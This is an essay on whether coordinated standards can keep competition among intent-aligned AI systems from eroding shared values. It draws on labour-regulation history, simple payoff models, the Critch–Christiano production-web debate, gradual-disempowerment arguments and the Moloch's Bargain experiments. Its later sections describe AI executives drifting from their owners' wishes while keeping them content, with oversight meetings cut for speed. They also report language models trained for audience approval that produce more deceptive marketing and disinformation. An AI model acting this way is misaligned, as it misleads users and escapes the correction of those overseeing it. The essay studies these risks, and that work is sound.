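# Can coordinated standards stop competition between intent-aligned AIs from eroding values? The evidence of labour regulation

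## How competition can wear down a standard that everyone prefers

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Much of it addresses a fairly narrow version of the problem called intent alignment, which means building a system that tries to do what its user or operator wants. Some researchers argue that a world full of such systems could still lose much that almost everyone values, because users compete with one another and those who sacrifice something valuable may win. One proposed remedy is a coordinated standard, a rule that competitors adopt together by law, treaty or contract so that none gains by ignoring it. Reformers and governments have been trying this remedy on working conditions for about two centuries, with mixed results.

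### What intent alignment leaves open

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns the system's aim, not its skill, so a system that misreads an instruction or misses a side effect can still be intent-aligned.

Christiano's definition doesn't address what users want or what they do to each other. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom* that the operator may want something that harms other people. They call a system directly aligned if it serves its operator regardless of its externalities, which are effects on others who never agreed to them and aren't compensated. A socially aligned system also takes into account everyone else it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network,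 finds that it sharply increases political polarization, and changes nothing. The model is directly aligned because it does what the developer built it to do, but it isn't socially aligned.

Harm to a rival is not necessarily a failure in this sense. Korinek and Balwit also describe two corporations in fierce competition, each with an AI system that wins market share at the other's expense. They count both systems as socially aligned because society permits competition that benefits consumers and stays within the law. Competition becomes a problem when it erodes something that the rivals and the public would all have preferred to keep.

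A separate worry is that AI systems could change what their users want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* includes a simulation in which human-like agents choose among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, while an AI adviser nudges the value of whichever action it recommends. The nudges were a two-hundredth as strong as random drift, yet over 10,000 steps the agents ended up choosing almost entirely one action. The simulation assumes the nudging, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems would do this. The argument about competition applies even if every user's wishes stay fixed and every system serves them perfectly.

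### Value erosion and the race to the bottom

Dafoe (2022) argues in *AI Governance* that companies or states racing to build powerful AI may cut corners on safety because caution slows them down. More generally, he argues that when something of value trades off against performance in a high-stakes contest, competition pushes the contestants to sacrifice it. He calls this value erosion, and his present-day candidates include privacy, sustainability, relative equality and competitive markets. On the last of these, Mark Zuckerberg planned to tell Congress that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". By that argument, the US should tolerate a dominant firm at home in order to compete abroad. But Facebook had its own reasons to dislike a break-up. Firms facing a costly rule will plead foreign competition whether or not the pressure is real, so the plea alone is weak evidence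 of that pressure.

A standard can erode through a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower it in response to one another until it is lower than most of them would have chosen. The encyclopedia entry *Race to the bottom* traces the idea to the United States in the late 1800s and early 1900s, when states competed to attract corporations by offering easier charters.

Such a race need not reach the bottom. Dafoe borrows a model from auction theory in which two rivals bid up the risk they will tolerate until one gives in, and each bids on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. Even so, in this model a leader who thinks winning matters as much as avoiding nuclear war would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe expects real races to be worse than the model, since leaders may misjudge the risks, fail to see how much risk the other side is taking, or care about winning for its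 own sake.

### Two firms and a fine

In this example, two firms sell the same product, and each can keep or drop a standard, such as a limit on working hours. Their profits, in invented numbers, are as follows.

| | Firm B keeps it | Firm B drops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A keeps it | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| Firm A drops it | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

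If firm B keeps the standard, firm A earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops the standard, A earns 8 by dropping it too and 5 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping the standard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 8 each, although both would prefer that they had both kept it and earned 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Nobody in the example is stupid or malicious. If each firm had a perfectly loyal AI adviser that could only recommend keeping or dropping the standard, both advisers would recommend dropping it. Researchers dispute whether loyal advisers could also negotiate a way out. A simple promise to keep the standard wouldn't help, because each firm would gain 4 by breaking it.

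Repeating the choice can help firms keep the standard. Suppose the two firms choose every year, each can see what the other did, and each threatens to drop the standard for good if the other ever does. Cheating then brings a one-off gain of 4 and a loss of 2 in every later year. If there is always at least a two-thirds chance of another year, each firm does at least as well by keeping the standard. But this relies on the firms watching each other closely, and it gets harder as the number of firms grows.

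The more usual solution is a penalty. If F is the fine for dropping the standard and p is the probability that an inspector catches the firm and collects the fine, a firm that drops the standard expects to lose pF. When its rival keeps the standard, the firm gets 10 by keeping it and 14 − pF by dropping it, so it has no reason to drop it once pF reaches 4. When the rival drops the standard, the firm gets 5 by keeping it and 8 − pF by dropping it, so a pF of 3 is enough. A fine of 20 with a 20% chance of being collected gives an expected penalty of exactly 4, which covers both cases but leaves the firm indifferent if its rival keeps the standard. Any higher expected penalty makes keeping the standard strictly better.

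When the expected penalty is between 3 and 4, the likely result is that one firm cheats and the other stays honest. At 3.5, for example, a firm facing an honest rival still prefers to cheat (10.5 against 10), while a firm facing a cheating rival prefers to stay honest (5 against 4.5). The honest firm then earns 5 while the cheating firm earns 10.5. With no rule, both would have earned 8, so a fine that is slightly too small can leave a law-abiding firm worse off than having no rule at all.

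This way of thinking about law enforcement goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which treats the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as things a society can choose. In theory, halving p and doubling F leaves the deterrent unchanged. In practice this only works up to a point, because a firm has no reason to fear a fine it can't pay. With a 2% chance of detection, the fine in the example would have to be 200, about fourteen times the most that either firm can earn.

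Real penalties are often too low to give firms a financial reason to comply. Stansbury (2025), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage*, calculated that a typical American firm would have such a reason only if it expected a 47% to 83% chance of being caught by the Department of Labor, or a 25% chance of a successful lawsuit. A typical British firm would have to expect a 44% to 56% chance of detection. By the formula above, the American range means that a firm caught by the Department pays only about 1.2 to 2.1 times what it saved. The actual chances are much lower for many firms, and Stansbury concludes that they would probably stay too low even with a realistic increase in enforcement capacity, so penalties have to rise as well. The calculation covers only the financial incentive, and many firms presumably pay the minimum wage anyway, out of habit or decency or because they couldn't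 hire for less.

Dafoe's conditions for escaping a race between great powers are much the same as the elements of this example. The parties must agree on which actions are unacceptable, find a way to observe compliance (p), and provide enough incentive, usually a sanction, to make compliance worthwhile (F). But no inspector has authority over all states, and a state that lets others look closely enough to verify its compliance may expose its military secrets.

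### A firm the rule does not reach

Now suppose a third firm, based abroad, sells into the same market. It ignores the standard, and domestic inspectors can't fine it. It takes 4 from each home firm that keeps the standard, because it can undersell that firm, and only 1 from each home firm that has dropped it.

| | Firm B keeps it | Firm B drops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A keeps it | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 13 |
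| Firm A drops it | A earns 13, B earns 1 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Firms now have more to gain from cheating. A home firm that drops the standard while the other keeps it gains 7 (13 instead of 6), so the old fine of 20 would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 35%.

The bigger change is that both home firms now earn more without the standard (7) than with it (6). In the original example, each firm was tempted to cheat but still had good reason to want the rule, because binding both firms raised its profit from 8 to 10. With the outsider in the market, even a firm that would never cheat has a reason to ask for repeal. Heavier fines can stop cheating, but they don't remove that reason. With these numbers, the home firms turn against the rule only if the outsider takes over 2 more in profit from a firm that keeps the standard than from one that has dropped it.

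A government can respond with a market-access condition, which lets goods in only if their producer meets the standard. If the foreign firm stays away, the original table applies again. If it complies, it competes on equal terms and might take 1 from each home firm, leaving each with 9, which is still better than 7. This remedy protects sales at home but does nothing for exports.

*Trade, investment and labour* (Zandvliet, 2019) recounts how British wool manufacturers responded in 1831 to parliamentary reformers' proposals for an eleven-hour day, a minimum age of nine and a ban on night work for children. Manufacturers from Scotland and the north of England, worried in large part about exports, resolved that the measures would raise their prices and let foreign producers compete successfully in markets that Britain held because its goods were cheap. Charles Hindley, a Member of Parliament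 who had supported the proposal, later told a Royal Commission that labour conditions were as fit a subject for treaties as the slave trade. Daniel Legrand, a Swiss reformer, went further in an 1855 appeal to governments, calling an international labour law "the only possible solution". The same reasoning appears in the constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, through which governments, employers and workers agree labour treaties. Its preamble describes any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions as "an obstacle in the way of other nations".

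Legrand was wrong that only international law could protect workers. As Zandvliet notes, European states passed their first labour laws without waiting for a treaty, because the abuses were too grave for the public to tolerate, and they kept legislating while trade between them grew. Demand for common rules became stronger later, when reformers turned to less shocking conditions.

The ILO's preamble is about nations, and the example also works with governments in place of firms. Each government lowers its standard to attract business, and they all end up with less protection than they wanted. But this version needs more assumptions. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance, and identified two conditions for a race between jurisdictions. Firms must actually move across borders in response to differences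 in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. The survey found that both conditions hold only rarely. More often, domestic politics leaves different places with different rules, and where rules do converge, the cause is more often imitation or deliberate harmonization. This finding doesn't settle whether a standard protects anyone, because firms may ignore a standard even if the government never lowers it.

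### Labour regulation as a test

The example suggests three questions to ask about any real standard: whether it stayed in force under competition, whether those it covered obeyed it, and whether outsiders could undercut it. The answers can differ. On Stansbury's figures, the American minimum wage stays in force even though many firms have little financial reason to obey it.

A rule that costs nobody anything will survive any amount of competition, and *Riding the Wave of Trade* (Huberman and Meissner, 2009), a study of labour laws before 1914, notes that many firms would already have met the legal conditions before the laws passed. It also warns that similar-looking laws differed in coverage and compliance. The date a law was adopted is therefore not evidence that anybody's working day got shorter. Britain, for instance, long allowed children under twelve to work half days if they attended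 school part-time.

Labour regulation is a fair test of coordinated standards because it has the same structure as the example. A firm that obeys a minimum age or a limit on hours can face costs that its rivals avoid, and many of those rivals were in other countries, beyond the reach of the law. Employers and reformers at the time both named competition as the obstacle, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on hindsight. Governments also tried several remedies, including national laws, tariffs and treaties, so we can compare them.

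The evidence from labour regulation has limits. Standards may have survived because countries grew richer, regardless of what the rules did. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, presents a theoretical model in which opening up to trade leads each country to choose stricter labour standards than it would in isolation, because trade raises incomes and richer people want more protection. In the same model, the entry of additional countries can still push standards down, depending on whom a country competes with, so competition can do real damage even while standards rise. The people whom labour laws protect could also strike, complain to an inspector and, increasingly, vote, whereas privacy has no trade union to defend it. Dafoe suspects that workers owed part of their gains to the rising value of human labour, which AI could reverse. Finally, a parliament that weakens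 a factory law can restore it ten years later, so the history of such laws is poor evidence about permanent losses, and Dafoe warns that in the long run competition could lock in undesirable values.

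## The argument that aligned assistants are not enough, and the replies

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a story about competition between automated firms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, software companies start selling an assistant that can manage a firm's staff and money. Managers use it to automate most of their own jobs, and firms that don't do this fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another because they negotiate and deliver faster. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years it can run without outside supplies, and most of its firms have retired all their workers on generous terms.

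Nobody stops the process, because goods are cheap and plentiful, and antitrust law, which judges firms by their effect on consumers, provides no grounds for action against them. The firms' own directors can't tell whether the firms still serve people or merely keep them happy. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

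Critch tells the story several ways to show that the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Critch calls this kind of competition a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Likewise, fixing or shutting down one firm wouldn't change where the economy is heading. Critch therefore wants both to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and to weaken competitive pressure.

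The version of the argument with competing governments depends on the kind of race between jurisdictions that Carruthers and Lamoreaux found to be rare. But software firms could presumably move more easily than cotton mills, so we may underestimate the danger if we judge by the historical record.

### What an aligned firm would do

In the comments under Critch's post, Paul Christiano objected that the story contains misaligned AI. In the story, the firms' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training has tuned for productive business practices. Such a system isn't trying to do what its owners want. Critch would have called the firms imperfectly aligned, but he accepted "misaligned". So the story as first written doesn't show that intent alignment is insufficient, and the argument moved on to whether anything like it could happen if each firm's AI served its owners.

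Christiano thought this was hard to imagine. He argued that an aligned firm would automate just as fast and join the same trading network, but would give the proceeds to its shareholders or spend them as they wished. If the shareholders ran short of food or air, the firm's AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano asked where, in this account, an aligned firm ever uses its resources against its shareholders' interests. He also asked why its automated chief executive wouldn't warn the board and work with it to find a way to avoid the danger.

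Critch replied that the board would give the fatal order itself. In this scenario, the AI chief executive regularly meets the directors to check that it's still doing what they want. The meetings slow the firm down, and rivals have already cut theirs. The AI warns the directors that with fewer meetings its decisions will drift further from their wishes, but they tell it to cut the meetings anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but none can arrange it, partly because antitrust law hinders deals between competitors. The AI has obeyed its instructions throughout, like the loyal advisers in the two-firm example, and Critch attributes the failure to the bargaining between the boards.

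Christiano still called this misalignment. He sees an executive that keeps the directors content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want as a textbook case of the problem that alignment research is supposed to solve. Another participant suggested that the two men had different situations in mind. If a small team can check the system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and boards that skip the check are giving in to competitive pressure. But if a proper check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, nobody has solved alignment yet. This difference seems to account for much of the disagreement.

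Critch also thought that small departures would add up. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, almost nothing would be left. This arithmetic assumes that the losses compound. A system that kept checking what its owners wanted could correct earlier mistakes, although Critch doubted that systems would do this reliably.

Christiano doubted that neglecting human interests would give anyone much of an edge. Suppose people on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share will have fallen by about half. In the simplest model, where wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by less than a third, and the group is still about 6,900 times richer than when it started. Taxes and wars typically redistribute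 wealth much faster than that. Critch agreed that looking after people would cost very little in the long run. He was worried about the early years, when gains from automation, each too small to make leaders negotiate, could together give an advantage to the side that neglected human interests.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, expected governments to step in. A few large powers control much of the world economy and even more of its AI and computing industries. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, they would learn that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including themselves. These governments could then force a slowdown. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders' own lives are at stake, and contrasted it with cutting carbon emissions, where the motive is much weaker. He allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even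 with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

Shulman's reply is strongest when the risk is extinction, and it weakens as the harm gets milder. Value erosion doesn't have to kill anyone, and a government that would halt a race to save its leaders' lives may not halt one to protect privacy or leisure. Climate policy is probably the better comparison for losses like these.

Loyal advisers can also be wrong. One participant described two countries that leave military decisions to AI systems which are honest but much worse at bargaining than their governments believe. Each system persuades its government in good faith that hair-trigger threats are safe, then commits the country to them, and a war follows that neither side wanted. Such systems would still count as intent-aligned. Shulman thought it unlikely that leaders would delegate so completely to systems so bad at forecasting.

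Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, suggested that once AI is aligned, people could leave much of the bargaining problem to it by asking it to design systems that cooperate better. Critch wanted more researchers to work on cooperation directly, since companies already have strong reasons to make AI do what they want. Critch and Shulman also judged the risk differently, though neither relied on data. Critch put at least a 10% chance on a race to the bottom between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century, while Shulman thought that reasonably good intent alignment would remove most of the risk.

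### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) locates the danger in institutions more than in any single bargain. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and staff the army, so they do better when people are healthy, educated and reasonably content. The paper treats this dependence as the more important reason, and as easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

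AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people would weaken their influence as both workers and consumers. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If wages disappear, most people will also lose their power as customers, unless governments redistribute on a scale they have never attempted. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off but lose their influence over where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

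Their closest existing example is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar income rather than taxes on its citizens. Such governments have less need to listen to their citizens. But even a rentier state needs people to run its police and army, and those people can refuse orders. A state with automated security forces would lose that check as well.

Competition drives the process. A firm that keeps close human oversight loses business to a firm that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that has replaced them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that states that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. The pressure may start before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will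 probably compete first by teaming up with AI assistants. If these teams outperform unaided people but their work reflects human values less well, more and more of the important work will shift to them.

Labour law could make things worse, because stricter protection for human workers increases what an employer saves by replacing them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an employer of people has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems face few equivalents. Human workers then have to compete with AI workers that the standards don't cover.

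Fixing one institution can also weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they are now in a different weak position, because they depend on the state for nearly everything and it gets its money from AI instead of from them.

One reply is that citizens could vote to stop this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of corporation for AI agents, gives this as part of its answer to the worry about disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they fear that politicians will come to depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them, and even for knowing what the law is. The dispute is over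 whether votes are enough once governments no longer need voters' taxes, labour or military service. No state has yet been in that position, so neither side can cite an example.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption in these scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while it wears down the society around it. An economy in serious trouble might be unable to keep building chips and power stations, which could stall AI progress. Such a collapse would itself be terrible, but the objection counts against treating complete disempowerment as the natural end point.

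### An AI representative for every person

Jan Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that giving every person a loyal AI representative would help only at the margin. Firms and governments could buy more and better AI than most individuals. A large company can already hire better lawyers than a person suing it, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent has a chance of outwitting them. Kulveit doesn't expect a cheap model to beat the best one available.

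Companies would also gain more than individuals from handing their thinking to AI. A company's employees now lose information and misunderstand one another, while its AI systems could share everything and follow a single plan. But the AIs representing a million citizens would still have to reconcile a million different sets of wishes. Kulveit concedes that nobody has a good theory of how a gap in intelligence changes the outcome of a negotiation. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems bargain, but had to cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

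One commenter replied that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate far better than human negotiators, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage. Another proposed a kind of parliament, run by the government, where each citizen's AI is equally powerful and debates under fixed rules. This is close to Kulveit's own answer that people need a state committed to empowering its citizens. But *Gradual Disempowerment* counts the state among the institutions that AI will make less responsive, so citizens would probably have to secure such a state while it still needed them.

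### How many people would have to agree

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that human wages could vanish, but not that humanity as a whole would lose control, because people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Competition also doesn't require owners to give up their property, since an owner can let an AI run the business unsupervised and still collect the profits.

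Most people own little capital, though, so Davidson expects these forces to concentrate power in a small group. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson thinks the people at the top could protect themselves without much difficulty. The few states and companies that lead in AI deal with each other repeatedly, and governments can regulate the companies. Truthful AI would warn all of them where they were heading and help them negotiate. Under those conditions, he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies could all drift into losing control. The process would also be slow enough for people to study and respond to.

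He then tries to build the strongest case against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People pick up beliefs that excuse what they are already doing, for example that AI systems deserve resources of their own, or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years. Truthful assistants are still on sale, but fewer and fewer people want one. Intent alignment offers little protection, since a user who doesn't want bad news can ask an obedient assistant to leave it out.

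Even if Davidson is right about the leaders, relative equality could still be lost. Dafoe lists it among the values vulnerable to competition, and it can disappear without harming the most powerful people. A small group that can agree easily may well choose terms that suit only its own members.

### Rivals who will bargain and rivals who won't

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people who worry about competition often conflate two problems that need different solutions. He accepted that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but thought human values still might. When a parent hires a guard to protect the children, the guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it and the children benefit. AI systems could do all the world's work on similar terms. Carlsmith also assumed that engineers had solved the technical problem of making AI systems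 pursue the goals they were given, and asked whether good values could still lose.

They could lose through negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In an arms race, both countries would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Similarly, rival powers racing to settle other galaxies might burn huge amounts of resources for speed, when all of them would prefer to go slower. Nobody wants the waste, so an agreement can end it if the parties can make believable commitments. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about this, partly because better technology may make such commitments easier.

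An agreement doesn't help against a rival that doesn't value what the agreement would save. To explain this, Carlsmith used what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that actors with good values can copy whatever strategy makes their rivals succeed. For example, an AI-run power that wants to make people happy and one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips (a stock example of a pointless goal) both need resources first. They can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them, so neither has a built-in advantage. Christiano had similarly asked Critch why people who love power for its own sake would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but invest just as hard.

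Carlsmith's answer is that some actors may want growth itself. Suppose that burning up a galaxy would get a fleet to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker wouldn't do this, because it wants the galaxy's matter for paperclips, and it would happily sign a treaty against the practice. An actor that only wants to keep expanding would burn the galaxy. It has no reason to sign, since the treaty would slow its expansion to save something it doesn't care about. Its rivals could offer it resources in exchange for restraint, but it would use them to expand. They also couldn't copy its strategy without destroying what they were competing for. Carlsmith called such actors locust-like, but said during the questions afterwards that he regretted the label.

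The assumption can also fail in more ordinary ways. A rival may be willing to lie and steal. The winning strategy may cause suffering, which only some competitors mind. Actors who care about people have to spend resources protecting fragile human bodies, while others don't. A reckless actor may pull ahead because it doesn't check whether its plan is wrong, even by its own standards.

A firm that refuses to employ young children faces the ordinary version of this problem, because it would have to give up its principle to copy a rival that employs them. If all the owners dislike the practice and continue only because the others do, they can agree to stop. An owner who sees nothing wrong with the practice may refuse to agree, and then the others need a law.

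Carlsmith saw constraining competition as the only remedy for rivals who won't bargain, either by preventing such actors from coming into existence or by stopping them from growing too strong. Governments might have to forbid certain kinds of AI, or limit military power, reproduction or expansion into space. He found this frightening because whoever holds that much control could use it to build a tyranny, or could be wrong and bring learning and experiment to a halt. Constraining competition may not even be possible, because it happens at many levels at once, and people who seek money or power as a means can come to want it for itself. He still concluded that the best futures would need a good deal of constraint, at least on actors that want growth for its own sake.

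The case for strong controls depends heavily on how likely such actors are, and Carlsmith said little about that. If everyone is competing reluctantly, controls designed for fanatics would bring most of the danger and little of the benefit.

### Avoiding a future that nobody chose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* sets out what it would take to escape competitive pressure altogether. He calls the alternative an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmland feeds more people than an equal area of hunting grounds, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone either took up farming or lost their land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond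 called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had made the choice.

He identifies three conditions that could each prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same through agreements between states.
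- A strong defensive advantage would let communities ignore their rivals, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had the ships to reach them.

Coordination doesn't always need a government. Assadi cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's account of how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

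States find this harder because they may hide their strength from each other and can't easily bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could give that country 60% of the disputed resources instead of fighting. But the stronger country might use its gains to demand more the following year, and no court could stop it. One proposed remedy is for the parties to a treaty to deposit large sums in advance, which they lose if they break the treaty.

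AI might help here too, for instance if rivals jointly built machines to enforce their treaties, but they would first have to trust the machines. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that secretly cheated but looked honest to expert readers. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons that never existed. Assadi is similarly cautious about the popular idea that advanced AI systems will trust each other because they can read each other's code. If they resemble today's neural networks, reading the code may reveal very little.

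He turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. Write G for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage. Then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G and no C).

With invented values of 80%, 60% and 70% for the three probabilities, the bound is about 34%. Someone who puts each at only 20% gets 0.8%. So a person who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident that one of the conditions will hold, or fairly confident that each of them will. The figure is a lower bound because a world government, for example, might exist and still fail to control competition. It leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, for which Assadi makes a separate adjustment. It also assumes that competition is certain to win if all three conditions are absent,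 and a sceptic should attack that premise.

Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them more competitive. Assadi thinks such choices survive because the modern world is unusually rich and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate them. If growth and invention eventually slow down, competition could start eliminating them again. On this view, even two centuries of successful regulation would be weak evidence about the very long run.

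### Whether competition destroys values at all

Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in December 2025 that fierce competition can produce values as well as destroy them. Plankton live close to the edge of survival in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Under what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, when one type becomes common, other species gain by specializing against it, which reduces its advantage.

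He added that human values come from the same kind of struggle. A group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight alone. Affection and friendship help people cooperate, and anger moves them to punish cheaters. If competition between our ancestors produced kindness, competition between many AI systems might produce something we would recognize as kindness too.

Millidge listed conditions for this to happen. The competitors need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They also need to gain from trade, communicate well, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. AI systems might not meet these conditions, because one system could become far stronger than the rest, or systems could merge instead of cooperating. They might also be intelligent enough to work out exactly when betrayal pays, and so have no use for a general rule against it.

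The requirement of equal power is the most worrying for people. A society of AI systems could be fair and generous among its members and still neglect humans, who would be too weak to matter to it as partners or enemies, just as friendship among humans has done little for farm animals. Millidge's argument gives some reason to expect cooperation to survive competition, but much less reason to expect it to include people.

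### Why competition may have favoured people so far

Dafoe reports a common objection to the idea of value erosion, which is that most people have become richer and freer over the past two centuries while countries and firms competed fiercely. He replies that earlier technological revolutions, such as the arrival of farming, didn't obviously improve people's lives, so the last two centuries may be the exception. Industrial machinery made workers more productive, and later economies gained even more from workers who were educated and free. National power came to depend on such citizens and their support. AI could end this dependence if it replaces more labour than it assists and if governments can manage without public support.

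The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because labour became more valuable, countries grew richer and the right to vote spread over much the same period. Child labour laws fit it imperfectly, because children were among the first workers whom legislators protected, even though they had no vote and little bargaining power. But the adults who demanded those laws had economic and political power, which Dafoe worries AI could take away.

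*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of AI systems that have goals of their own. While the systems still depend on people, competition between them increases the share that people receive, much as competition between employers raises wages. Once they no longer depend on people, human cooperation is worth nothing to them, no matter how many systems compete.

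Goodwill only partly fills the gap in this model. When several AI systems care about people, a gift from one satisfies all of them, so each has a reason to leave the giving to others. A system gives only if every system that cares more has already given everything it has. Wealthy owners of perfectly obedient AI could face the same temptation when deciding whether to support people who own nothing. A tax on all the owners would remove that temptation.

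## Experiments in which language models compete

The dispute has rested on stories, analogies and simple models, but since 2025 researchers have also had language models compete in simulated markets. Competition in these markets can cause two different problems. It may push a firm to train its AI in a way that makes the AI stop following instructions, which is an alignment failure. Or AI systems that faithfully follow their instructions may together produce a result that none of their users wants, as in Critch's story.

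### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different life stories. Each member read two messages about the same subject, wrote down some thoughts, and picked one of the messages.

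El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to write more like whichever of its two messages most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience members had thought of both messages. For each setting, they trained on 1,024 products, candidates or articles and tested on another 1,024.

To measure misconduct, the researchers gave GPT-4o each message together with its source text and asked whether the message misrepresented the product, spread disinformation or did other kinds of harm. They checked 100 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 88.

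In the paper's headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair are on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the 6.3% increase in sales means that simulated customers, who made no actual purchases, preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The misconduct figures are relative increases from a low base. Deceptive marketing, for example, rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand.

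The sales and election pairs also mix results from different training runs. In the sales pair, the 6.3% comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from Llama with text feedback. In the election pair, the vote gain comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen. The table below groups the results by model and method.

| Setting | Model and method | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before and after training | Relative change |
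| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% to 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% | −28.9% |

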